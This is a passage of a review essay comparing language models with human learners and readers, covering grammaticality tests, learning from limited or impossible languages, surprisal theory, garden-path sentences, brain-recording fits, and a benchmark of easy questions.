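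Lau and colleagues compared such scores with people's ratings of how natural sentences sounded. They produced sentences with a range of faults by machine-translating good sentences into another language and back. A recurrent network's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.53. In a 2020 study, BERT and a similar model reached 0.70 to 0.74 with a different correction. In 2026, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate sentences directly, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.89. The studies used different sentences and different kinds of correlation, so the figures give only a rough idea of the improvement.

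Models can sometimes pass minimal-pair tests by using shortcuts. A simple model that counts short word sequences does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a widely used collection of English pairs. To rule out such shortcuts, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on English-like text in which the subject always stood directly before its verb. This text fits both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that a verb agrees with the nearest noun before it. The networks still favoured "The key to the cabinets is on the table" over the version with "are".

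This is strong evidence that a network can learn a rule based on sentence structure without examples that require it. But the result depends on the training task. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions, and those networks learned a rule based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues used the same data with a more realistic training task, and their networks learned the structural rule.

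### Asking a model for its judgement

Linguists usually find out what speakers consider grammatical by asking them. In 2023, Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada did the same with three OpenAI models. They wrote ten sentences, five of them grammatical, for each of eight kinds of construction, and asked each model ten times whether each sentence was grammatically correct. The models tended to answer yes, so they did better than chance on the grammatical sentences and worse than chance on the ungrammatical ones. They also changed their answers when the question was repeated. The 80 people who took the same test were much more accurate and consistent.

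In a 2024 reply, Jennifer Hu and colleagues, including Mahowald, compared the probabilities that models gave to the grammatical and ungrammatical versions of Dentella and colleagues' sentences, rather than asking the models questions. Accuracy was high overall, and the differences in probability also followed finer variations in people's judgements. Gary Lupyan, another co-author, reports that even when asked directly, ChatGPT with GPT-4 was better than people at judging whether sentences met the norms of correct English.

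Both sets of results can be right, because a network may give an ungrammatical sentence a low probability and still answer yes when asked whether it is grammatical. Lupyan notes that models with only pretraining seem unable to give explicit judgements, although their surprisals separate good sentences from bad ones. The probabilities are better evidence of what a learner can get from text, because they don't also test skill at answering questions.

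But comparing two versions of a sentence is easier than judging one on its own. An English speaker can reject "Snails died the old" without seeing a corrected version, while a minimal-pair test never requires the model to classify a sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical. Leivada and colleagues argued in 2025 that probabilities are not a reliable guide to what a model represents about syntax. High accuracy on minimal pairs shows that a model is sensitive to a rule, but not that it treats violations as errors.

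Elliot Murphy and colleagues returned to direct questions in 2025 with a version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Besides the requests for tree diagrams and the "glart" question, their tests included sentences such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds acceptable until one tries to work out what it compares. The model had trouble with these sentences and with explaining why some sentences are more acceptable than others. It also confused requests for ungrammatical sentences with requests for meaningless ones.

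Some of these failures are weak evidence that models differ from people. Many English speakers also accept the sentence about Russia at first, so a model that accepts it is making an error that people make too. Newer models have also done better, for example on the "glart" question, though Futrell and Mahowald admit that they picked an especially odd example and that one-off prompts are a poor way to evaluate models. In Lupyan's informal experiment, GPT-5 succeeded at writing grammatical nonsense, a task that requires separating grammar from meaning and that o3 had failed.

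Failures at drawing syntax trees or explaining judgements may show only that a model is bad at talking about grammar. One example in Murphy and colleagues' commentary is harder to explain this way. Models accepted "Eight eighteen resigned seventeen this eight twenty-one any ten warning" as grammatical, though speakers can reject that string without training in linguistics. The error resembles the tendency to say yes that Dentella and colleagues found, so it may come from how models answer questions, but users who want a sentence checked will still get the wrong answer.

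### Where models and people still differ

Some apparent failures of grammar disappear when researchers give models and people similar help. Lappin describes a test by Yair Lakretz and colleagues that used sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man holds are for his car". GPT-2 and a related model were almost perfect at making "holds" agree with "man". When the researchers added a phrase like "near the cabinet" after "man", the models' accuracy fell below chance. People generally do better on such sentences.

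Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people in these experiments had received instructions, whereas the models had been tested without any preparation. He gave two versions of the language model Chinchilla a couple of example sentences before testing them. The smaller version then did at least as well as people, and the larger one did better than people on almost all the constructions. With eight examples, both versions improved further.

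The remaining difference on this task is that models do better than people. Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen attribute such results to memory. A transformer has exact access to every earlier word in its context, while people find it harder to connect two words as more material comes between them. A model that finds these sentences easy may have learned the same agreement rule as people, but it can't be applying it under the same memory limits.

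Lappin reports another difference between people and models, in how context affects their ratings of sentences. If people read a passage before rating a sentence, their ratings move towards the middle of the scale, even if the passage is irrelevant. When Jang and colleagues showed people a picture instead, this shift largely disappeared, but it appeared in the ratings of models that process images. Jang and colleagues suggest that people can disregard a picture while they judge a sentence, whereas a model's calculations include everything in its context. Two systems can thus rank sentences in nearly the same order but reach their ratings in different ways.

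These differences concern memory and attention, but Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt argue that networks also learn different rules than people do. Their example involves sentences in which a word appears far from where it is understood. In "What did the engineers ignore?", the word "what" is understood as the object of "ignore". Speakers can form many such questions, but not "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?" Linguists call the phrase "the claim that humans need" an island because a question word cannot be moved out of it.

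The same restriction applies to constructions that look different. English speakers also reject "It is syntax that engineers ignore the claim that humans need" and "Syntax is easy for the engineers to ignore the claim that humans need". Similar restrictions occur in unrelated languages. Generative linguists explain this by proposing that speakers represent all these constructions in the same way, so that one restriction covers them all.

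Networks learn that questions cannot reach into islands, though less robustly than people do. In a 2024 experiment, Howitt and colleagues gave a network extra training on grammatical sentences like "It was syntax that the humans needed". The network became better at rejecting island violations in sentences of that type, but it stopped rejecting them in sentences with "easy to". A learner that applied one restriction to both constructions should not lose it in one after training on the other. Sasha Boguraev and colleagues later found that some of these constructions share mechanisms inside a network, which suggests that networks generalise across them. Lidz and Howitt reply that they do so only when the constructions look much alike.

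The experiment is good evidence that a network can pass a test on islands without having the general rule that linguists attribute to speakers. It doesn't show what larger models do, but researchers could repeat the test on them. If a larger model passed, that would show that text is enough to learn the general rule, but researchers would still have to ask how much text it took.

### Words heard and words read

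Children hear roughly seven to ten million words a year, according to figures that Ármannsson and colleagues cite. Ethan Wilcox and Elissa Newport use rough figures of 100 million words for a human learner and 30 trillion for a large language model.

| Learner | Amount of language |
|---|---|
| Child, one year | 7–10 million words |
| Child, first ten years | 70–100 million words |
| Llama 3.1 405B | more than 15 trillion tokens |
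| Large language model, Wilcox and Newport's figure | 30 trillion words |

By Wilcox and Newport's figures, the model gets 300,000 times as many words as the person. A child who hears ten million words a year would need three million years to hear the model's 30 trillion. Lidz and Howitt write of a model trained on "450 million years of input", which is over a hundred times too high by this calculation, but their point still holds at the lower figure.

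A training collection can contain less to learn than its word count suggests. Lampinen, commenting on Futrell and Mahowald's article, cites a study that found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a standard collection. Those copies contain about 3.5 million tokens, but a reader learns nothing new after the first copy. Removing such duplicates makes models learn better and more efficiently. Lampinen thinks that models may benefit from more data partly because it contains more variety, and that a child's surroundings provide variety in other ways. In one experiment, artificial agents that learned instructions while acting in a three-dimensional environment applied them to new combinations much better than agents that learned from flat images of the same scenes.

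The BabyLM challenge tests what models can learn from an amount of language closer to what a child hears. Its organisers invite researchers to train models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller competition, and test them on minimal pairs and other tasks. In the 2024 round, the best of 31 entries combined two kinds of training, predicting the next word and filling in missing words. None of the entries that also learned from images beat the organisers' baseline models. Scores rose with the amount of computing used in training. A limit on words therefore does not make the learning process childlike, since a network can go through the same text many times and children do not hear past conversations replayed.

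Wilcox and Newport, who favour this kind of research, acknowledged in 2026 that BabyLM models still "fall short of people". They conclude that current designs cannot learn all the correct generalisations from a plausible amount of text. In 2023, for example, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on speech addressed to children and tested how the networks formed yes-or-no questions. The networks predicted the speech well, but their questions fitted a rule based on word order better than the structural rule that English speakers use. Ahuja and colleagues' networks succeeded, but they had learned from artificial text. Together, the studies show that networks can learn structural rules from limited evidence but don't reliably do so from ordinary speech to children.

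Generative linguists explain the gap by proposing that children start with innate knowledge of grammar. Researchers have tested a version of this idea by building grammatical structure into networks. Futrell and Mahowald report that this makes learning somewhat more efficient but leaves most of the gap. They think better general learning methods are more likely to close it, though no such method has yet done so.

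R. Thomas McCoy's results give the generative explanation more support. McCoy and colleagues trained a network on many artificial languages whose syllables followed the principles of a generative theory. The network could then learn the syllable patterns of a new language from 100 examples, whereas a standard network needed 20,000. So a bias towards the right kind of structure can greatly reduce the data a network needs, at least for syllables. McCoy and Thomas Griffiths extended the method to syntax, but Jeffrey Bowers replied that it had not made language models much more efficient. These experiments show that an innate bias could help a learner but cannot show that children have one.

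### Impossible languages

If children have biases that language models lack, the models might also learn languages that no child could. Noam Chomsky and two co-authors claimed in 2023 that systems like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". They relied on a 2020 study in which Jeff Mitchell and Bowers found that recurrent networks learned some unnatural languages as easily as real ones.

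Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, tested the claim in 2024. They altered a collection of English text in several ways and trained a separate network, built like a small GPT-2, on each version. In some versions they shuffled the words of each sentence, at random or in a fixed order that depended on the sentence's length. In others they reversed words. In the subtlest versions, they kept the word order but moved the verb's agreement marker four places to the right, so that "She cleans the very dusty shelf" became "She clean the very dusty shelf S". No known language has a rule that requires counting words in this way.

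The researchers measured surprisal throughout training to compare how quickly the networks learned. The networks learned every altered version more slowly than English, which refutes the claim that such networks learn all languages equally well.

Bowers and Mitchell object that the largest differences are uninformative. A randomly shuffled language has no word order to learn. A language with a different fixed order for each sentence length amounts to many languages, which any learner should find harder than one. They write that the networks learned several of the more orderly altered languages almost as easily as English. They add that every learner must do badly on some kinds of data, so a few failures should be expected and don't offset the successes.

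Tim Hunter raised the more specific objection that the networks may have had trouble simply with distance, since English attaches the agreement marker to the verb and the altered version puts it four words away. He proposed a fairer comparison, using a natural rule that also separates the marker from the verb, such as one that puts the marker after the whole phrase following the verb, however long that phrase is. If networks learned that rule more easily than the counting rule, that would show a bias towards phrases. Kallini and Christopher Potts take up Hunter's proposal as a useful next test.

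Later studies have given mixed results. Xiulin Yang and colleagues found that networks struggled with shuffled languages but easily learned several other impossible ones. Wilcox, a co-author of that study, concludes that the networks' preference for natural languages appears weaker than people's. Tianyang Xu and colleagues tested languages that are unlikely rather than impossible and found some of them harder for networks to learn than real ones, though they warn that errors in converting the text may have contributed. Imry Ziv and colleagues found that networks learned partly reversed text well. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues found that models performed equally well whether they were trained on scientific text written forwards or backwards.

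The results for reversed text are less surprising than they seem. The probability of a three-word sentence can be calculated from either end:

P(a, b, c) = P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a, b) = P(c) × P(b | c) × P(a | b, c)

An ideal predictor's total surprisal is therefore the same in both directions. Reversal also leaves neighbouring words next to each other. Futrell and Mahowald argue that networks have a bias towards information locality, meaning that they learn more easily when words that help to predict each other are close together. Such a bias would make shuffled text hard to learn and leave reversed text easy, which roughly matches the experimental results. Human languages also tend to keep related words close together, and the bias may help to explain why, but it cannot explain why no human language has the word order of reversed English.

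Futrell and Mahowald don't require a model to be limited to human languages, and they doubt that people are limited to them. In 2003, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers real Italian rules and invented ones, such as placing the word for "not" after the third word of a sentence. The participants learned the invented rules about as accurately and quickly as the real ones.

Musso and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains and found that activity in Broca's area, a region involved in language, increased as people learned the real rules but not as they learned the invented ones. Bolhuis and colleagues regard this as evidence that the brain distinguishes possible from impossible languages. The two findings are compatible if adults can solve an unnatural rule as a kind of puzzle, without using the system they use for language. If so, a network's success with an unnatural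 rule doesn't distinguish it from people unless researchers also find out how it succeeded.

The participants were adults who already spoke a language, so the study leaves open what an infant would do. Raising children on an impossible language would be unethical, but Newport and Jennifer Culbertson have run a closer test by teaching children miniature languages that violate common patterns. The children often changed these languages to restore the usual patterns. Kallini and Potts would look for this kind of limit in networks by changing the networks' design, for instance by weakening their near-perfect memory. They would then check whether the networks distinguish possible from impossible languages more as people do.

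### How learning proceeds

Even a network trained on less text might not learn in the same order as a child. In the developmental research that Lidz and Howitt describe, infants have learned something about which phrases go with a verb by 15 or 16 months, for example that "fix" takes an object. A few months later they can connect a question word with a verb further along in the sentence. Laurel Perkins and colleagues have built explicit models of learning that explain this order. Children would have no reason to look for a missing object in "What did she fix?" until they had learned that "fix" needs one. They can then notice that the object is missing after the verb and work out that "what" supplies it.

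Researchers can save copies of a network at many points in training and test each one, so Lidz and Howitt go too far when they say that large language models, by their nature, do not allow this kind of developmental analysis. Annika McDermott-Hinman and Roman Feiman use such studies to make a more convincing case against the models. Children's early vocabularies contain many nouns for concrete objects, followed by verbs and adjectives. Words like "of" and "the" come late, although children hear them most often. Early in training, by contrast, networks mainly produce "the", commas and full stops. Children also communicate with single words before they combine any, whereas networks produce correct grammar early and coherent content much later.

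McDermott-Hinman and Feiman attribute the difference to what each learner has to do. A child has to work out what words refer to, and visible objects are the easiest place to start. A text-only network has to predict words, and learning the most frequent ones improves its predictions fastest. The evidence is strong that networks and children take different paths, but it doesn't show that the children's path depends on innate grammar. A general-purpose learner that could see and had things to ask for might also begin with nouns.

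Children also go beyond the language they receive, which is harder to explain by learning from patterns alone. Deaf children without access to a sign language invent gesture systems with their families. These systems distinguish nouns from verbs and mark subjects more consistently than their hearing relatives' gestures do. Pupils at a school for deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language. The second group of pupils began to use positions in space to show that signs referred to the same thing, and later groups added further structure. Children who learn a sign language from parents who use it inconsistently can also end up with more regular grammar than their parents.

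Language models learn from text written by people whose language already has this structure, so their success doesn't explain how the structure arose. Small networks that have to communicate in simple games do invent codes in which parts of a message combine, but these codes are rudimentary. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman are unsure whether language models could produce a system as rich as a single deaf child's.

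People's ability to learn a new language's grammar declines around puberty, although their general skill at picking up statistical patterns improves during childhood. In experiments with language models, by contrast, learning one language speeds up the learning of a second. Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues produced something like the human decline only when they added a constraint partway through training that made the network's weights harder to change. This suggests that something in the maturing brain causes the decline in people, rather than experience with a first language alone.

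## Whether models process sentences as people do

A model could learn the same grammar as an English speaker and still use it differently when reading. People take in a sentence word by word, with limited memory, and slow down more at some words than at others. Researchers can time these slowdowns in milliseconds and compare them with a model's surprisals. This comparison gives them evidence about processing that tests of grammatical knowledge can't provide.

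### Surprisal theory and how researchers test it

John Hale in 2001 and Roger Levy in 2008 set out surprisal theory, which links the effort of reading a word to how unexpected the word is. In its usual form, reading time rises in a straight line with surprisal:

reading time = a × surprisal + b

The constant a is the time that each bit of surprisal adds, and b covers everything else, such as the word's length. Surprisal is a logarithm, so the effect of a change in probability on reading time depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. A fall from 0.99 to 0.01 should slow a reader as much as a fall from 0.0099 to 0.0001, because the probability shrinks 99-fold in both cases.

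Hale justified the theory by considering how a new word rules out some of the possible structures of a sentence. If the word rules out structures that together held three quarters of the probability, a quarter remains, and the word's surprisal is −log₂ 0.25, or 2 bits. Levy showed that surprisal also equals how much the reader's beliefs about the structure change, which makes it a plausible measure of mental work.

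To test the theory, researchers record how long people spend on each word of a text. They use either self-paced reading, in which each key press reveals the next word and hides the last one, or an eye tracker, which measures how long the reader's gaze rests on each word. Short, common words are quick to read and also tend to be predictable, so researchers have to separate the effect of predictability from the effects of length and frequency. In a typical procedure, described in *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026), researchers fit one regression that predicts reading times from a word's length, frequency and position, and from the length, frequency and reading time of the word before it, because difficulty often spills over to the next word. They then fit a second regression that also includes a language model's surprisals. The language model's fit is how much better the second regression predicts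 reading times that neither regression was fitted to.

Surprisal theory has done well on ordinary text. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites a study by Ethan Wilcox and colleagues in which surprisals from language models predicted reading times in eleven languages. It also cites an analysis of more than 2.2 million data points from six English datasets, in which Cory Shain and colleagues found that reading time increased linearly with surprisal.

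Buxó-Lugo and colleagues mention an error in some of this evidence. In 2025 the maintainers of the Natural Stories Corpus, a collection of self-paced reading times cited by more than 120 papers, announced that the original release had misaligned the times and the words by one position. Surprisal had still predicted the misaligned times. A regression that includes neighbouring words can partly compensate for such a shift, but then its success is weak evidence about which word caused the difficulty.

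### Better predictors, worse fits

In early studies, models that predicted text better also fitted reading times better. This made sense if readers' expectations reflect the statistics of what people write. From around 2022, the relationship reversed in studies of more powerful models. In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported that larger models predicted text better, but their surprisals fitted reading times worse. In another study that year, they found that the fit peaked after about two billion tokens of training, whereas Llama 3.1 was trained on more than 7,000 times as many.

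*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (Cotterell, 2026) lists several replications. One found the reversal in four families of models and four collections of reading times. Another excluded the test passages from the training data, so the models could not have memorised them. A third found the same trend in brain scans.

Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen's explanation, in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), is that current models predict words much better than people can. They attribute this partly to the models' long-term memory. Someone who doesn't know where Elvis Presley was born won't expect "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but a large model can predict it. Models predict proper names much better than readers do, and the gap is greater for larger models. In a related experiment, some training on biology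 and physics textbooks helped models predict the reading times of people with expertise in those subjects, but too much training made the predictions worse.

The other cause they propose is transformers' verbatim short-term memory, which also helps them with long-distance agreement. When a passage repeats, models may give each word of the second copy a probability close to one. People can't predict the repeated words nearly as well, and their reading doesn't speed up as much as it would if they remembered the passage word for word.

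Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary and suggest several remedies. Developers could train models on less text, restrict their access to earlier words, or give partial credit during training for words with similar meanings, so that other cities would also be fairly predictable in the sentence about Elvis. Oh and Linzen also want new experiments on people, such as asking readers whether they already knew a fact and checking whether those who knew it read the sentence faster.

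In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) argue instead that the time people spend on a word in ordinary text depends mainly on simple statistics, such as how often that word follows the one before it. Readers usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds and have to plan that eye movement at least 110 milliseconds in advance. They often start to move on while the brain is still processing the previous word, so they may not have time to use a full understanding of the sentence.

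Their data fit this account. Among simple counts from large text collections, the frequencies of single words and word pairs correlated best with reading times, and the correlation weakened as sequences got longer. Across three families of neural models, those whose surprisals most resembled such counts fitted reading times best. Networks learn these short patterns early in training and more complex ones later, which would explain the peak at two billion tokens. However, a network at that stage has also memorised fewer facts, so the peak is compatible with Oh and Linzen's explanation too.

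Other measures complicate both accounts. Michaelov and Levy note that models trained on more data better predict some other signs of language processing, including the N400, an electrical brain response 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word appears. If better models were too good at prediction to resemble people, they should fit the N400 worse as well. The reversal therefore seems to depend on what researchers measure.

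How well a model predicts reading times may also depend on which layer researchers examine. Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues extracted next-word probabilities from the inner layers of 30 models and found that they often fitted reading times better than the final output did. *The Depth of a Prediction* points out that this analysis picked the best layer for each dataset and tested it on the same data, which favours the inner layers. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) cites a later finding that shallower layers suit ordinary reading, while deeper ones better capture difficulty in complex sentences. The inner layers of a large network may thus give predictions closer to a reader's than its final output does.

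### Models that forget

If perfect short-term memory makes models unlike people, forgetting should make them more humanlike. *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction* (Thamma and Heilbron, 2025) tested this with small transformers trained on 10 million or 100 million words from the BabyLM collection. To make a network forget, Thamma and Heilbron reduced the influence of earlier words on its predictions, with a greater reduction for words further back. For their main comparisons, they trained ten pairs of networks, and the two in each pair differed only in whether they forgot.

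Forgetting that began immediately made the networks slightly worse at predicting text and appeared to cause spelling errors. But when the networks kept the last three to seven words intact and forgot only earlier ones, accuracy on minimal pairs rose by about one percentage point with the smaller training set and 2.3 points with the larger one. Most connections in a sentence are between nearby words, and a network with built-in forgetting doesn't have to learn this from limited data.

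Yet the forgetful networks predicted reading times worse, in self-paced reading and in eye tracking. Vast training data does not explain this, because the networks learned from roughly as much language as a child hears. Nor were the networks too good at predicting rare words. The errors were concentrated on those words, but the researchers did not find that the networks increasingly underestimated the time people spent on them.

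Two other studies found that favouring recent words improved the fit, but in one the researchers chose the strength of the preference to match the reading times, and in the other the preference extended over much longer stretches of text than human working memory does. Thamma and Heilbron fixed the form of forgetting before the reading tests, so their result is a better test of whether a humanlike limit produces humanlike reading. Their result counts against a simple version of Oh and Linzen's proposal, though a rule based only on distance ignores that human forgetting also depends on which words matter.

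### Garden-path sentences

Garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong first analysis, are a harder test of surprisal theory. One example is "The girl fed the lamb remained calm despite having asked for beef." Most readers first assume that the girl is feeding a lamb. At "remained" they discover that somebody fed lamb to the girl. In the control sentence, "The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm", the words "who was" rule out the wrong analysis. The garden-path effect is the difference between the two sentences in reading time at "remained" and the words just after it.

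In 2024, Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues published a large benchmark with self-paced reading times from 2,000 people. For sentences like the one about the girl, readers took over 300 milliseconds longer on the three words starting with "remained" than in the control sentence. GPT-2's surprisal for those words was about 4 bits higher than in the control. On ordinary sentences, each bit added roughly 2 milliseconds to reading time, so surprisal predicted a slowdown of only 8 milliseconds. At that rate, a 300-millisecond slowdown would require 150 extra bits, which would make the three words about 10⁴⁵ times less probable than in the control.

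In *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects*, Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026) tested 16 models on a different construction, as in "Before the recruiters could adapt the policy changed", and found a smaller but still large shortfall. They used self-paced reading and the Maze task, in which participants build a sentence by choosing between two words at each step.

| Study and task | Observed slowdown | Slowdown predicted from surprisal |
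|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, self-paced reading | over 300 ms | about 8 ms |
| Maina-Kilaas and Levy, Maze task | about 450 ms | about 155 ms |
| Maina-Kilaas and Levy, self-paced reading | about 69 ms | about 13 ms |

The last row covers sentences in which the revealing word was not the final one. The models' predictions for ordinary words were off by only a few milliseconds on average in both tasks. Some theories predict that readers become more committed to a wrong analysis the longer they hold it. The researchers found no clear sign of this in the middle of sentences, which is consistent with surprisal theory.

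### Do models keep more analyses in play?

The shortfall might arise because models can keep many analyses of a sentence at once, while people keep only a few. A reader who has dropped the right analysis of "The girl fed the lamb" (that the girl was fed the lamb) should have much more trouble with the next word, "remained", than a system that has kept that analysis.

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested this idea with networks that predict the structure of a sentence along with its words. Such a network calculates the probability of the next word under each analysis and takes a weighted average. Suppose it gives the wrong analysis a probability of 0.99 and the right one 0.01, and that "remained" has a probability of 0.0001 under the wrong analysis and 0.1 under the right one:

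P(remained) = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011

That is a surprisal of about 9.8 bits. If the network drops the right analysis, the probability falls to 0.0001 and the surprisal rises to 13.3 bits. But at 2 milliseconds per bit, the extra 3.5 bits add only 7 milliseconds.

The real networks behaved similarly. The researchers varied the number of analyses the networks kept from 1 to 1,000. The predicted garden-path effects were generally larger with a few analyses than with hundreds, but they were always far too small. They were still too small when the researchers removed every correct analysis. The networks gave the word "remained" too high a probability even under an analysis that made it ungrammatical. On ordinary sentences, the networks fitted reading times better when they kept more analyses, so a single fixed limit could not explain both results.

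Timkey and colleagues conclude that readers probably do something besides predict, such as going back to reanalyze the sentence. An earlier eye-tracking study supports this. Surprisal could account for the slowdown when readers did not look back, but it greatly underestimated how often the revealing word made them reread. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) proposes a measure based on how much readers revise their beliefs about the sentence's structure rather than how unexpected the word is.

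### A model that fits, and the problem it raises

Researchers had tested only existing models, so another model might still explain the slowdown through surprisal. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) built one by training GPT-2 further on the reading times from Huang and colleagues' benchmark. They tested it on sentences with different ambiguous verbs and different words at the critical point.

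Before this training, the smallest GPT-2 accounted for 7% to 19% of the human slowdown on the word after the revealing one, depending on the construction. Afterwards it accounted for 73% to 83%, and it also fitted reading times for ordinary text better. However, it predicted text somewhat less well, and its accuracy on minimal pairs fell from 82% to 80%. Training on one garden-path construction improved the predictions for the others too, so the model had not merely memorised where to predict a delay.

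The method did not work well for relative clauses. People take longer to read "attacked" in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator". The usual explanation is that they have to recall the reporter from further back. Surprisal predicts the opposite, because the verb is easier to guess once more of the sentence has appeared. Even after training on such sentences, the best model captured only 22% of the difference in reading time, and its fit to ordinary text mostly got worse.

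The success helps surprisal theory but also raises doubts about whether it can be tested. Yoshida and colleagues ask what evidence could refute the theory if researchers can retrain a model whenever it fails. Cotterell proves more generally that, under mild conditions, there is a language model to fit any given pattern of reading difficulty.

Suppose only two words can follow a phrase, and people take 4 milliseconds longer to read the second. If each bit of surprisal adds 2 milliseconds of reading time, the second word's surprisal has to be 2 bits higher. A model that gives the words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has surprisals of about 0.32 and 2.32 bits, which differ by exactly 2. A model can match a longer delay by giving the second word a lower probability. Almost any reading times are therefore compatible with the claim that *some* model's surprisals match them.

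Cotterell argues that the theory used to be testable because researchers assumed that the right model was the one that best matched real text. Researchers then found that models that predict text better can fit reading times worse, which undermined that assumption. A replacement assumption needs support from outside the reading data, such as research on memory. Cotterell compares retraining a model to fit garden paths with the search for Vulcan, a planet that astronomers proposed to explain oddities in Mercury's orbit and never found. The comparison is a little harsh on Yoshida and colleagues, who present their model as proof of what is possible and raise the problem of refutation themselves.

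### Predicting brain activity

Researchers also compare models with brain recordings. They give a model the same story that a person hears and record its internal states, which are long lists of numbers. They then fit a regression that predicts the person's brain activity from these numbers, and test it on parts of the story that weren't used to fit it. Such predictions have worked for brain scans, magnetic recordings and recordings from electrodes inside the skull.

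*A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) explains that successfully predicting brain activity from a model's internal states shows that information relevant to the brain's response is easy to extract from the model, but not which parts of those states carry it. If a brain area responded to stories about food, for instance, any model whose states reflected the topic could be used to predict some of that area's activity, even if the model analysed the sentences very differently from the brain. Critics complain that such studies merely relate one poorly understood system to another.

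*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori and Kay, 2026) addresses the complaint by replacing the raw numbers with features that people can interpret. The features that capture the most general information in the model best explained the brain responses. This is some of the strongest evidence that the match between models and brains involves a central part of what models represent, not an accidental by-product. Surprisal, included as a separate predictor, explained activity in the frontal language areas fairly well on its own.

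High scores can still be misleading. In related work on reading times, *The Depth of a Prediction* reports that untrained networks reproduced much of the fit achieved by the internal states of trained networks of the same size. An untrained network has learned no language, so some of the trained networks' success must come from giving the regression many numbers to use. Studies of the brain also need to compare trained networks with untrained ones.

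### What a fit shows at each of Marr's levels

At the computational level, which concerns what a system computes and why, the results for ordinary text support the claim that reading effort depends on predictability. A model's good fit to reading data is better evidence when researchers choose the model for reasons independent of that fit. For example, Michael Hahn and colleagues built a model that keeps only the earlier words most useful for prediction, within a fixed memory limit. In three new experiments, it correctly predicted patterns of difficulty in sentences with several nested clauses. A poor fit could mean that the model's predictions differ from the reader's expectations, or that the difficulty does not come from expectations at all.

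A good fit to human data is weak evidence that a model matches people at the algorithmic level, meaning that it uses the same procedure. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the word probabilities that GPT-2 and a similar model, Pythia, gave as output. But when they extracted guesses from an early layer for a sentence about Easter Island, most of Pythia's were strings of brackets and punctuation, while GPT-2's included "the" and "a". If two networks can reach such similar predictions by different procedures, so can a person and a network. Experiments that change a network's procedure, by making it forget or drop analyses of a sentence, are more informative.

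Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object to making models more humanlike just to improve their fit to human data, and single out Oh and Linzen's proposals. The objection is fair when researchers adjust a memory limit until the model's predictions match the data, but less fair when they take the limit from research on memory and risk the predictions being wrong, as Thamma and Heilbron did.

Reading times provide almost no evidence about the implementation level, the physical machinery. Brain recordings provide more direct evidence, but a model can match the information in them without sharing the brain's machinery. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, judge that language models still differ significantly from brains in how they implement their abilities. Recordings could still help settle the dispute about garden paths. Yoshida and colleagues suggest investigating whether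 the brain represents competing analyses at the same time. If it does, a reader who reaches "remained" already has the right analysis available and doesn't need to build it.

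## Whether correct answers rest on stable understanding

Reading times show how hard people find a sentence, but not whether they understand it well enough to use it. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer claimed that language models lack humanlike concepts, based partly on BERT's dependence on cue words such as "not". Current systems are far more capable than BERT, so the claim needs testing again.

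Someone who understands a question gives the same answer when only the wording changes, and a different answer when a small change alters the facts. A system that relies on associations with familiar wording should do well on familiar questions but worse after either kind of change.

Some earlier results fit this prediction. Lappin describes tests in which a system reads a sentence such as "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and decides whether it implies "Some men are playing a sport". Models do very well on questions like those in their training data, but their scores fall quickly on questions from other sources. Keller and Eisenmann cite van Duijn and colleagues, who tested whether models could work out what one character in a story thinks another believes. Large models such as GPT-4 passed the standard version but did not always pass reworded ones.

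### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations that change its wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

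The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variations, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Random errors alone would produce much of this drop. A model that errs at random on 3% of its attempts gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Errors that repeatedly fall on the same variation would be better evidence of a missing concept, because they would show that a change of wording or layout had caused them.

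Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore can't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, but it does show that some of these failures persist in newer models.

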